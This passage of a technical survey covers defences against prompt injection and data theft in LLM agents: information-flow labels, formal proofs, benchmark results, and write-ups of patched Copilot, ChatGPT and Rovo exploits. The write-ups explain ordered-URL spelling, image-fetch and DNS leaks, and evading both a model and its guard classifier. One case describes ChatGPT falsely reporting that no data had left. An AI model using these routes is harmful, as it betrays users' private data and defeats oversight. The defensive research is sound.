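1. The model proposes a file path that it found in the log. The path is still untrusted.
2. Trusted code puts the path into a standard form and checks it against the policy and the current contents of the repository.
3. If the path passes, the code issues a new value that records its type, its source and the one field that it may fill.
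4. Just before the tool runs, a program checks every field of the call. It rejects a path issued for the file field if the path turns up in the field for approval.

Santos-Grueiro calls the code in the second and third steps a declassifier. It makes untrusted data usable as trusted data, which Myers and colleagues call endorsement. The same construction can also release secrets. For example, a program could look up Alice's calendar and issue "free on Thursday" for use in one reply to one client.

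The final check covers both where a field's text came from and what influenced it. A tool's name may come from the developer's own list, but the field is untrusted if something in the log led the model to pick that tool. The call itself must also be authorized, including how often it happens and in what order. These requirements resemble the two parts of robust declassification.

The agent may also copy a line of the log into a comment as opaque data, which is text that cannot authorise anything. If another agent reads the comment later, the text counts as untrusted input again. Because the design protects integrity but not confidentiality, the summary for Maria could contain Bob's secret and still pass as opaque data, so a company would also need the permitted-flow policy.

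Santos-Grueiro tested the design on 400 runs of programming tasks and observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through. The agent completed the task safely in 231 runs. In 73 runs the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 nothing authorised the proposed change, and in 35 the agent made an authorised change that did not solve the task.

Security depends on the checks in the second step, and Santos-Grueiro treats their completeness as a separate problem. If the code accepts any of 10,000 files in a repository, whoever wrote the log can still choose among them, an influence of about 13 bits, but the code guarantees that this influence stays in one field.

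### Approving the exact message

A person can judge a summary when a list or simple check can't. But asking Alice whether to send the summary to Maria is useful only if Alice sees the exact message Maria will receive. An agent may instead show Alice a draft and then call the model again to write the final email, or show her only the first paragraph or the name of the variable that holds the text.

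*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running long-lived agents, addresses this with one-time releases. It ties each release to the agent that requested it, the recipient, the exact payload, and the versions and labels of the source documents. The release is valid only for the current task permissions and the current version of the recipient list. The system checks these again when it sends the message, which uses up the release.

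| What changes after Alice approves | Result if the approval covers "the summary to Maria" | Result with a one-time release |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewrites the summary | Maria gets text that Alice has not seen | The payload no longer matches, so the system refuses |
| The name "Maria" now leads to another address | A stranger gets the summary | The recipient no longer matches, so the system refuses |
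| The agent tries to send a second summary | The old approval covers it | The release is already used up |
| Someone edits a source document | The summary goes out with outdated labels | The source version no longer matches, so the system refuses |

If the system crashes while sending an email, it may be unable to determine whether the email was sent. Zhang has the system record the outcome as unknown and does not let it retry without checking first. The system may request a receipt from the email provider if the provider supports this.

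Santos-Grueiro uses a similar method for automatic checks. The system computes a fingerprint of the whole action, including the tool, its fields, the user it acts for and the state of the files. If any part of the action later changes, the fingerprint changes too, and the tool does not run.

Even with a match, Alice may not have understood what she approved. If her screen hides part of the message, such as invisible characters or the full address behind a link, the release covers that part too. She might also overlook a remark about Bob in a long summary.

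In Zhang's system, a release permits secret data to leave but does not make untrusted data trusted. If the sending tool requires trusted text, it still won't send the Project X summary after Alice approves its release. This keeps her click from also counting as an endorsement of the text, but the company must then provide a separate way to endorse it or let the tool accept untrusted text. The system also can't stop Maria from forwarding the message.

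Zhang reports that in 119 cases no unauthorised effects occurred and none were wrongly refused. Zhang says these results apply to the tested configuration and are not general rates. The results do not measure how often people approve something they should have refused.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

Typed values and approved messages limit what an agent puts into its tool calls, but an outsider can also learn confidential information from which calls the agent makes. If an agent sends a client a harmless greeting only when an account balance is above a threshold, the client learns something about the balance when the greeting arrives.

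Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which ignores such leaks. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the data that look the same to the outsider, written d₁ =_L d₂. Suppose that a run starting from d₁ takes certain steps, and let g be the combined effect of exactly these steps on the data. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

```
d₁ =_L d₂   implies   g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)
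```

The definition applies the same steps to both states, whether or not the agent would have taken them in both. If the steps copy the balance into an email, the run violates explicit secrecy because the outsider gets a different email from each state. A run that sends a fixed greeting satisfies explicit secrecy, even if the agent would have sent nothing with the other balance.

Explicit secrecy does not cover information revealed by the order of tool calls. Suppose an agent has to write to five clients and a planted instruction makes the order depend on a secret. The 120 possible orders can carry 6.9 bits per run, so 19 runs could reveal a 128-bit key to someone who sees the order. The definition also does not cover timing or the length of network packets. The proof assumes a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

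Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, a weaker property, because full noninterference would essentially forbid any call that may write public data after a call that may have read secrets. Explicit secrecy still stops direct copying, and tools that track private data on phones and in web browsers rely on the same compromise.

A system that also tries to track the agent's choices can miss the branch a program does not take, as in the CaMeL example with the hidden balance. The usual remedy is to stop the program when a decision based on a secret is about to change something with a public label. But an observer may be able to see whether the program stopped. If it stops when the balance is high and finishes when it is low, that observer learns one bit about the balance.

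Most theorems about information flow allow a leak of this kind. Leaking one bit may be acceptable, but retries can leak many more. Suppose the policy blocks each attempt exactly when the next digit of a binary secret is 1. For the secret 1011, the attempts are blocked, completed, blocked and blocked. Anything that records these outcomes has the whole secret after four attempts, or a 128-bit key after 128 attempts.

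Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries after a failure. Its label checks run inside an interpreter, but the retry loop is ordinary Python code outside it. Each retry starts without labels, even though it depends on earlier attempts. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the leak, but without a formal guarantee. Another flaw caused CaMeL to treat untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. Careful developers can evidently miss such cases, which is a good reason to prove that a system handles all of them.

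### A language with labelled conversations

To prove this, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, the small language with forked conversations described earlier. A program in LLMbda can add a message to a conversation, receive the model's response, fork the conversation or clear it. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages sent to it.

The model can respond with data or program code. Code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label, so any code the model writes after reading a secret, untrusted email can produce only secret, untrusted results. The proofs do not assume that the model behaves well or resists prompt injection.

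One of LLMbda's test programs shows why the conversation needs its own label. The program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, it sends a second message telling the model to set x to true. It then asks for x. LLMbda stops the run when a decision based on a secret leads the program to write to a public conversation. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not be enough, because the program doesn't send the second message when the secret is false. The conversation would then stay public, and the answer "false" would reveal the secret.

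### Noninterference for random answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing two single runs does not show whether a secret made a difference. Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that an observer sees the final result q under two different secrets. Some runs never finish, so the probabilities may add up to less than 1. Their definition, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, requires

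```
Σ max(μ₀(q), μ₁(q)) ≤ 1, summed over all visible results q
```

This is equivalent to their formulation, in which a third set of probabilities adds up to no more than 1 and is at least as large as both for every result. For example, suppose an agent produces a report after reading an account balance:

| Visible result | Probability with a low balance | Probability with a high balance | Larger of the two |
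|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Short report | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 90% | 70% | 100% |

The program meets the definition because the last column adds up to at most 100 per cent, which means the two sets of results could have been identical if more runs had finished. If a high balance gave a short report in 20 per cent of runs, the column would add up to 110 per cent. Unfinished runs could then no longer account for the whole difference, so the program would violate the definition.

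The definition also limits how much the visible results can differ:

```
½ · Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ average probability that a run does not finish
```

In the example, the left-hand side is half the sum of 30 and 10 percentage points, or 20. The runs fail to finish 10 and 30 per cent of the time, which also averages 20. An agent that rarely gets stuck can therefore reveal very little in this way. If it always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

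Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program meets the definition by using an altered way of running programs. As soon as a step's label is too secret for the observer, the altered version skips the step and returns an empty value. They prove that this version gives the probabilities the definition requires: every visible result is at least as likely as in the real version, the probabilities never add up to more than 1, and they are the same for any two secrets that the observer should not be able to tell apart.

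The security proofs are written in Lean, a language whose software checks each step of a proof. LLMbda's interpreter, the program that calls the model and runs the agent, is also written in Lean. A further theorem shows that the interpreter's results have the same probabilities as those in the security proofs. This avoids a common problem, where researchers prove that a design is secure but developers build something slightly different.

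### Endorsing a value while keeping it secret

LLMbda programs can endorse untrusted values, meaning mark them as trusted, because many tasks require it. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The sending tool requires a trusted subject, so the program limits the category to the fixed list and then endorses it.

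Endorsing a secret password makes it trusted but leaves it secret. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets remain protected, under the probabilistic definition, whatever the attacker puts into the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. Endorsing too much can therefore make an agent act on a stranger's instructions, but it can't make the agent reveal data labelled secret in a public result.

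Endorsement also has no effect when untrusted data determines whether it happens. If a model reads a hostile email and then writes code that endorses a value, the code runs in an untrusted context and the value stays untrusted. A program that accepts only values from a list must therefore endorse the value before testing it, because an endorsement that depends on an untrusted test has no effect. The program then compares the trusted copy with the list and returns the original untrusted value if there is no match.

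An attacker can get around this protection if an earlier endorsement has made their text trusted. Code that a model writes after reading that text runs in a trusted context, and any endorsement in that code works again. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again. They have not defined exactly what this achieves or formally proved the log₂ n limit for endorsements from a list.

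### Results on the banking tasks

To test the language, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which writes a program for the user's task, tries it on invented data, and corrects it until it runs without errors. During these trials, payments have no effect and every file contains the same placeholder text. The agent then writes a final program, which runs on the real data. Because the error messages come from invented data, retries reveal nothing about the user's account. The final program can endorse values, but the model writes it before anything reads the untrusted data.

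The AgentDojo banking tasks consist of 16 user tasks and nine attacks, or 144 combinations. The researchers ran each combination three times on each of three models, which gives 1,296 runs. In 97 of the combinations, the attack requires a tool call or file access that would not appear in a sensible program for the user's task, so writing the program in advance usually defeats it. The other 47 combinations test the label checks. The last column of this table covers only those:

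| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks in the 47 harder combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 0 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% | 0 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 0 of 141 |
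| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 141 |

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program endorsed the details from the file, as the task required. Labels can't distinguish the real request from the false one because both would come from the same untrusted file. CaMeL's developers found the same attack in their own tests and excluded it from the threats CaMeL addresses.

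A limit of log₂ n bits would not help with this task either, because an account number can be almost anything. If the company had a list of 200 approved suppliers, a program could endorse only those accounts. The attacker's choice would then carry at most 7.6 bits, but the attacker could still redirect a payment from one supplier to another.

Garby and colleagues say the label rules block this attack when the program can't endorse anything. This follows from the design, but the experiment provides no direct comparison. Both attacks succeeded with GPT-5.2, but the researchers ran the version without endorsement only on the other two models, where no attack succeeded in either version. The table therefore doesn't measure how much endorsement weakens security.

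Endorsement seems to help the agent complete tasks. When it was removed, the completion rate in the absence of an attack fell by 12.5 percentage points with Qwen3.7-plus and 10.4 with MiMo-v2.5. There are only 16 tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend roughly 20 points in each direction, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. Some loss is expected, since three of the tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file.

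Comparing Randori to CaMeL with policy checks favours Randori, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly. The researchers also could not complete all their CaMeL runs under attack. The comparison to CaMeL without checks is more informative, and suggests that labels need not reduce performance much on these tasks.

Two attacks succeeded against unchecked CaMeL in the 97 supposedly easy combinations. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, so the agent wrote a program that could carry out any tool calls the file asked for. This let the file's author choose the agent's tool calls, which a fixed plan is supposed to prevent.

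### What the theorems assume

The theorems depend on several conditions:

- The developer has given every data source the correct label and put a check into every tool that needs one.
- All data sources are part of the program. In the banking tests, the account and its tools were data and functions inside LLMbda. Real services that change while the agent is running are outside the theorem.
- The probabilities of the model's answers depend only on the current conversation. A service that carried information from one conversation to another would break this assumption.
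- The observer sees the final result of a single run. The theorems don't cover how long the run takes, and someone who keeps restarting a blocked agent can repeat the one-bit leak from outside.

The integrity guarantee holds in full only for programs that endorse nothing, and the basic language does not prevent a planner from endorsing too much.

The proofs also do not cover the release that Alice's assistant needs. LLMbda as described can endorse data but has no command to declassify it. Garby and colleagues note that swapping the two kinds of label in the theorem would turn endorsement into declassification. This would preserve the integrity guarantee but give up the secrecy guarantee. A program could then declassify the Project X summary, making it public but still untrusted. That would satisfy the swapped theorem even if the stranger's email had determined which of Bob's secrets the summary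 contained.

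## Closing the channels that carried data out of deployed products

The proofs about LLMbda cover the results that a program returns. But a deployed assistant runs in a browser, on a network and alongside other services, and any of these can send data out while displaying or storing the model's output. In 2026 security firms described several such leaks in ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, most of them through routes where the vendor already had a safeguard.

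### Listing the output channels

A developer can list a product's output channels by following the model's output through every program that handles it and noting each program that contacts another computer or shows the result to other people. Opening a web page is one such channel. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a request sends the website the full address, and that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. If an agent opens an address with a password in it, the site's owner gets the password, even if the page doesn't exist.

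| Channel | What sends or exposes the data | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link in a reply | The user's browser | Click the link |
| Link preview in a messaging app | The app, which fetches the page to show a preview | Nothing |
| Image in a reply | The browser, which loads the image | Nothing |
| Web page that the agent opens | The vendor's servers | Nothing |
| Web search | The search tool, through the search terms | Nothing |
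| DNS lookup | Network software that looks up a domain name | Nothing |
| Email, message or call to an outside service | The tool | Approve it, if the product asks |
| Shared file or calendar event | The service that stores it, for everyone with access | Nothing |
| Saved document containing links | Background services that process the file | Nothing |
| Stored memory | Another channel, in a later conversation | Keep using the assistant |

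Link previews can leak data even if nobody clicks the link. The security firm PromptArmor points out that apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically send a request to the linked address to create a preview, so data can leave as soon as the agent replies. Documents can also leak data. The Hacker News mentions a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Excel that let planted text produce spreadsheet formulas that sent out a file's data. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a similar leak, which Microsoft has since patched, through Copilot's preview of HTML, the code for web pages.

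Memory belongs on the list because it can carry an attacker's instructions from a conversation that can't send data out to one that can, even though memory sends nothing by itself.

### Requests that the agent makes itself

Reprompt was a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Copilot accepted prompts inside web addresses, so an attacker could put instructions in a link, and anyone who clicked it ran them in their own logged-in session. Varonis, which found the flaw, reports in *Reprompt* (2026) that the attacker could ask for the user's location, a summary of the day's files or the topic of past conversations. Copilot sent out each answer by opening an address that contained it.

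Microsoft had anticipated this kind of leak, so Copilot usually refused to open an address without a good reason and could remove sensitive data from the address before opening it. But these protections covered only the first request. When the researchers had Copilot make each request twice, it removed a test phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. The attacker's server could also reply with further instructions, so inspecting the original link would not have shown what the attacker wanted. Harper writes in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed* that Microsoft learned of the flaw on 31 August 2025 and patched it on 13 January 2026, and that neither company has reported real attacks.

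Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal. An undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The attack reached the user's connected apps, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, and could retrieve the full text of emails. Copilot sent the data out through its function for summarising web pages, and the request looked to monitoring software like any other Copilot request for a web page.

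CoSnitch also included a flaw that needed no special link. A hostile web page could write instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise it. The instructions applied to every later conversation until the user deleted them, and changing the password didn't remove them.

Varonis reported the CoSnitch flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its own servers. The January patch for Reprompt had apparently not stopped attacks from getting in through a link or sending data out through a web request.

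OpenAI had dealt with the same entry point a year earlier. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI restricted the automatic running of prompts from links, based on which site the browser identified as the source of the request.

### Spelling out a code with fixed addresses

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them, so it couldn't append stolen data. In *ZombieAgent*, the security firm Radware describes how it got around this rule. The attacker supplied one address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out a secret by opening the matching addresses one after another. No address contained private data, but the attacker could read the secret from the order in which the requests reached their server.

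The instructions could arrive in a file the user shared or in an email that ChatGPT read when the user next asked for help with Gmail. They could reach the user's chat history, memories and connected accounts such as Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. OpenAI's servers made the requests before the user saw any answer.

Suppose an attacker wants a random 20-character code made up of lower-case letters and digits. There are 36²⁰ such codes, which is about 103 bits. If the attacker's list has N addresses and the server sees the requests in order, each request carries at most log₂ N bits, like a typed answer with N possible values. The attacker therefore needs

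```
requests ≥ 20 · log₂ 36 / log₂ N
```

This table also shows the effect of a limit of five requests per conversation. The last column assumes 50 characters per address:

| Addresses in the list | Requests for the whole code | Conversations with the limit | Length of the list in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 21 | 100 |
| 36 (one per character) | 20 | 4 | 1,800 |
| 1,296 (one per pair) | 10 | 2 | 64,800 |
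| 46,656 (one per group of three) | 7 | 2 | 2.3 million |
| 1,679,616 (one per group of four) | 5 | 1 | 84 million |

Under the limit, an attacker needs four conversations to steal the whole code with the simplest list, or two with a list of pairs, which would still fit in a long document. Stealing it in one conversation would take a list far too long for an email.

A rate limit is more useful if the secret expires. Suppose a six-digit login code is valid for ten minutes and the assistant may open one address from the attacker's list per hour. With a list of ten addresses, the attacker learns one digit and still has 100,000 possible codes to try. With a list of 1,000, they learn three digits and have 1,000 codes to try, so the login page must limit guesses too. For a password that stays valid for years, a rate limit only delays the attacker.

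Radware also showed that a shared file could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email before every later answer. OpenAI had tried to prevent ChatGPT from combining memory with connected accounts by blocking memory once a conversation had used a connected account. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and open the account afterwards.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or answering the second request from a stored copy. If an attack used 36 addresses, one per character, this would hide repeated characters, and only about one in 750 random 20-character codes has no repeats. However, Radware had already used a separate address for each character in each position, to keep the characters in order. A 20-character code then requires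 36 × 20 = 720 addresses, and the agent never needs to open one twice. The blog accepts that its suggestion would still allow limited leaks.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, nearly three months after Radware first reported it. That report describes only the firm's own tests. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT now opens links from emails only if they appear in a public index. This stops an attacker from using addresses that exist only in an email. In principle, an attacker could still publish 36 ordinary pages, wait for the index to include them and have the agent choose among them.

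### Images that leave through a permitted site

Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's Microsoft 365 data, had two safeguards to stop images from carrying data out. The page turned any HTML in Copilot's answer into plain text, and its content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load material from, excluded attackers' servers. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attack got past both.

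The victim clicked a Microsoft link that contained a prompt. Copilot searched their mailbox and put what it found, such as the subject line of an email with a security code, into the address of an image. The page converted HTML to text only after Copilot finished writing, when the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing's image search fetches pictures from any address it receives, so it sent the data to the attacker's server when it requested the image. The attack could also reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

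Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published its report on 15 June 2026. Varonis says Microsoft rated the flaw critical, while Penligent, another security firm, lists Microsoft's numerical score as 6.5, which is medium. Penligent also cites a US government assessment that records no exploitation.

Researchers soon found another way to get data out through Bing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) covers ReLeak, a group of flaws found by Cato AI Labs, the research team of a network-security company. The attacker only had to send an email, which Copilot might then read while handling an employee's normal request. In one version, Copilot put confidential information into an image address and Bing forwarded it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* says Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, weeks after the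 SearchLeak patch. Microsoft patched the Bing flaw on 15 November.

The same researchers had found EchoLeak, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* covered in June 2025, and they complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since then. Their employer sells protection against such attacks, but their tests support the complaint. Cato knew of no affected customers.

### Channels that developers believed closed

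ChatGPT can run Python code in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers that was supposed to have no internet access. Ordinary connections from the container failed, but it could still use DNS, the system that converts domain names into numerical addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains how data can leak this way. The lookup for a name eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain. If an attacker runs that server, a program in the container can send them data as part of the name, without connecting to them directly.

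The attack worked only if the victim pasted in a prompt, perhaps one advertised online as a productivity trick, or used a customised version of ChatGPT with hostile instructions. The attacker could then obtain messages, uploaded files and ChatGPT's own conclusions. In a demonstration with a medical assistant, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the assessment of their laboratory results. The researchers could also send commands back through DNS and run them in the container, outside the checks that apply to the conversation.

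Before ChatGPT sends data to an outside service, it normally shows the user what will be sent and where, and asks for approval. Here it did not ask, because the model did not treat running code in a supposedly isolated container as an external transfer. When the researchers asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. A model can't report traffic that it has no record of, so its answer can't be used to check whether data has leaked.

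OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reports no evidence of malicious use, while Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. The more cautious wording suits most of these cases because the leaks left few traces that a victim could notice.

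The other two ReLeak flaws were also of this kind. Copilot's code environment could send data to an outside server although, as Punto Informatico notes, Microsoft had documented that it blocked outgoing traffic. Microsoft patched this on 17 September. In the other flaw, Microsoft's background services opened links in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot had created, which sent out the data in the links' addresses even after the conversation had ended. Microsoft patched it on 11 November. A developer who listed only Copilot's own tools would have missed this channel, because a different program made the request.

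A setting can also appear to close a channel but leave it open. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a file with hidden instructions made Rovo, an assistant for Atlassian's workplace software, add project tickets and internal documents to a web address and open it. The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search, because that setting removed the search tool but not the tool for opening results. PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

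### What each control stops

Most of these safeguards failed because they covered one request, one stage of displaying an answer or one tool. A check at the last point before the network covers more, since every request has to pass it, including those that a browser or background service makes. The model's judgement can't replace it, as the DNS case shows. But even a complete check needs a rule about what to let through:

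| Control | What it stops | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of permitted sites | Direct requests to the attacker's server | Data that a permitted site forwards | Useful sites that are not on the list stay blocked |
| No addresses built by the model | Data written into an address | A choice among prepared addresses | The agent can't look up a record whose address contains, say, an order number |
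| Only publicly indexed addresses | Addresses prepared for one attack | A choice among public pages | New, private and personalised pages need approval |
| No remote images or previews | Requests made while displaying an answer | Links that the user clicks | Answers can't show pictures from the web |
| No network access for code, including DNS | Connections and lookups by the code | Whatever the code writes into an answer or file | The code can't download data or software |
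| Approval of each transfer | Transfers the user recognises as wrong | Transfers the user misjudges | Frequent interruptions |

Somebody should check what a site does with the URLs it receives before adding it to the permitted list. Varonis recommends reviewing every permitted site that fetches URLs for its users, as Bing does. Listing exact URLs is safer than listing whole domains, but the list is longer and someone has to maintain it.

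Controls on displayed answers have to work while the answer is appearing. A page can either check the whole answer before showing it, which makes the product feel slower, or treat everything as plain text from the first word. The second option would have stopped SearchLeak without making the user wait.

Attackers can also misuse requests for approval. The Hacker News describes Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack on Claude Code and Copilot Chat that exploits users' trust in confirmation dialogs to run malicious code. Stan Ventures, a marketing company that covers AI news, says that users tend to ignore the frequent warnings strict lists produce, and that this is one reason OpenAI looked for another method.

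### Removing one of three conditions

A developer who can't make every check reliable can design the product so that a failed check does less harm. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make theft possible: the assistant has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it has a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, an outsider can't steal data by planting instructions.

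This rule is a coarse version of the ban on releasing secret, untrusted data because it applies one label to the whole session. The developer doesn't have to know which sentence influenced which output, but the rule forbids many harmless releases that finer labels would allow.

Which condition to remove depends on the product. An assistant for public web research can work without private data, provided that it has no connected accounts and no memory of private conversations. An email assistant has to read both private messages and text from strangers, so it must lose the ability to send data out. For instance, it could display only plain text, open no web pages and save drafts that only the employee can send. If the employee sends a draft without reading it, the assistant can again send data out.

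Separate sessions let one person do both kinds of work. Suppose an employee wants to compare competitors' public prices with a confidential quotation. One session can browse the web without access to company files, and another can read the files but show output only on the employee's screen. The employee can copy the public prices into the private session, because an instruction planted in them could not cause data to be sent anywhere else. Copying the quotation into the web session would restore all three conditions. The sessions also need separate memories, and the separation has to hold in both directions. Under OpenAI's rule about memory and connected accounts, it did not.

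The main drawback is that the assistant can no longer complete a task that needs private data and the web at the same time. Like the permitted-flow policy, the rule doesn't prevent harm that requires no leak, and it gives no protection when the user is the attacker.

### What vendors have deployed

OpenAI describes a safeguard called Safe Url, meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information it learned in the conversation to a third party. The product then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says this applies to pages and bookmarks that its Atlas browser opens, and to searches and page visits by Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs operate in a sandbox that asks for consent when it detects unexpected communication.

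OpenAI checks links against a web index that it builds separately from users' conversations. If the exact address is already in the index, ChatGPT may open it automatically. Otherwise, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft*, the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. Requiring an exact match rules out most addresses with freshly added data, which makes it more reliable than a model's judgment of whether a request looks suspicious. According to Embrace The Red, some OpenAI developers may not know about the safeguard and may release features without it.

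Microsoft's products have had filters against planted instructions, checks on outgoing addresses, a content security policy and an isolated code environment. Microsoft patched the reported routes, but the reports give little detail about how the patches work. Google fixed the Gemini calendar flaw. The Hacker News lists another leak, GeminiJack, in which a shared document, invitation or email could expose company data through Gemini Enterprise.

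Anthropic designed Claude's tool for fetching web pages to prevent this kind of theft. Willison writes that the design had impressed him, but that Ayush Paul found a hole in it. Any such hole can matter because, in Willison's view, ordinary Claude chat is exposed to the lethal trifecta.

OpenAI also offers a setting that disables some features instead of trying to make them all safe. Blockchain.News reports that in February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which switches off high-risk agent functions, and "Elevated Risk" labels for external links.

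## Hardening the model and measuring what still leaks

Switching off features and closing output channels limit what a deceived model can do. Developers also try to make the model harder to deceive. This matters most where no rule in code applies, such as when a planted sentence slants a summary that the user is entitled to read.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers call the ranking of system prompt, user and tool results an instruction hierarchy. To teach it to a model, they produce conversations in which the levels conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to do something else. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the page's instruction.

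The method assumes that the model can identify a passage's level and that future attacks will resemble those in training. The first assumption is doubtful because Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its role tag.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that automatically generates new attacks to find weaknesses OpenAI can fix before release. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's latest models had already scored too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to show further progress.

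In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) writes that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. If these are the shares of attacks that failed, about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

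### Marking, repeating and rewriting outside text

Developers who can't retrain a model can change how outside text reaches it. Spotlighting puts markers around the text and tells the model that the text is untrusted. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the text, so that the attacker's instructions don't come last. Like a warning in the system prompt, both methods rely on the model giving the marker, reminder or warning more weight than a persuasive passage.

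In paraphrasing, another model first rewrites the document in neutral language. This assumes that rewording disables a planted instruction but preserves the useful facts. Paraphrasing is poorly suited to contracts or program code, where the exact wording matters.

Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, compared these methods on 45 tasks with invented financial, legal and general documents. The planted text imitated the document around it, for example as an analyst's comment recommending a different risk rating. This table gives the share of trials in which the model followed it:

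| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier) | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

Even with no defence, every attack that openly told Haiku to ignore its instructions failed. A tester who tried only such attacks would have reported an attack success rate of zero instead of 14.4 per cent.

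Paraphrasing was the only single method that clearly helped all three models. Llama Guard 4 gave little protection and made the assistants less useful. Pai reports refusal rates of over 90 per cent with it, but as a share of failed tasks. Haiku refused in 18 of all 90 trials, which is still a large loss of usefulness for so little protection.

The models are small, and the attacks steered conclusions rather than leaking data. Nor did Pai redesign the attacks for each defence.

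### Classifiers before and after the model

An input classifier checks a document or tool result before the model acts on it, and an output classifier checks the model's reply or proposed tool call. Anthropic uses both. Its prompt injection probes flag tool results that look like planted instructions, and auto mode, the default in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

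Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10 per cent of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1 per cent would get past both. But an attacker can look for text that both layers miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers optimised one part of the text against the model and another against its guard, and got past both.

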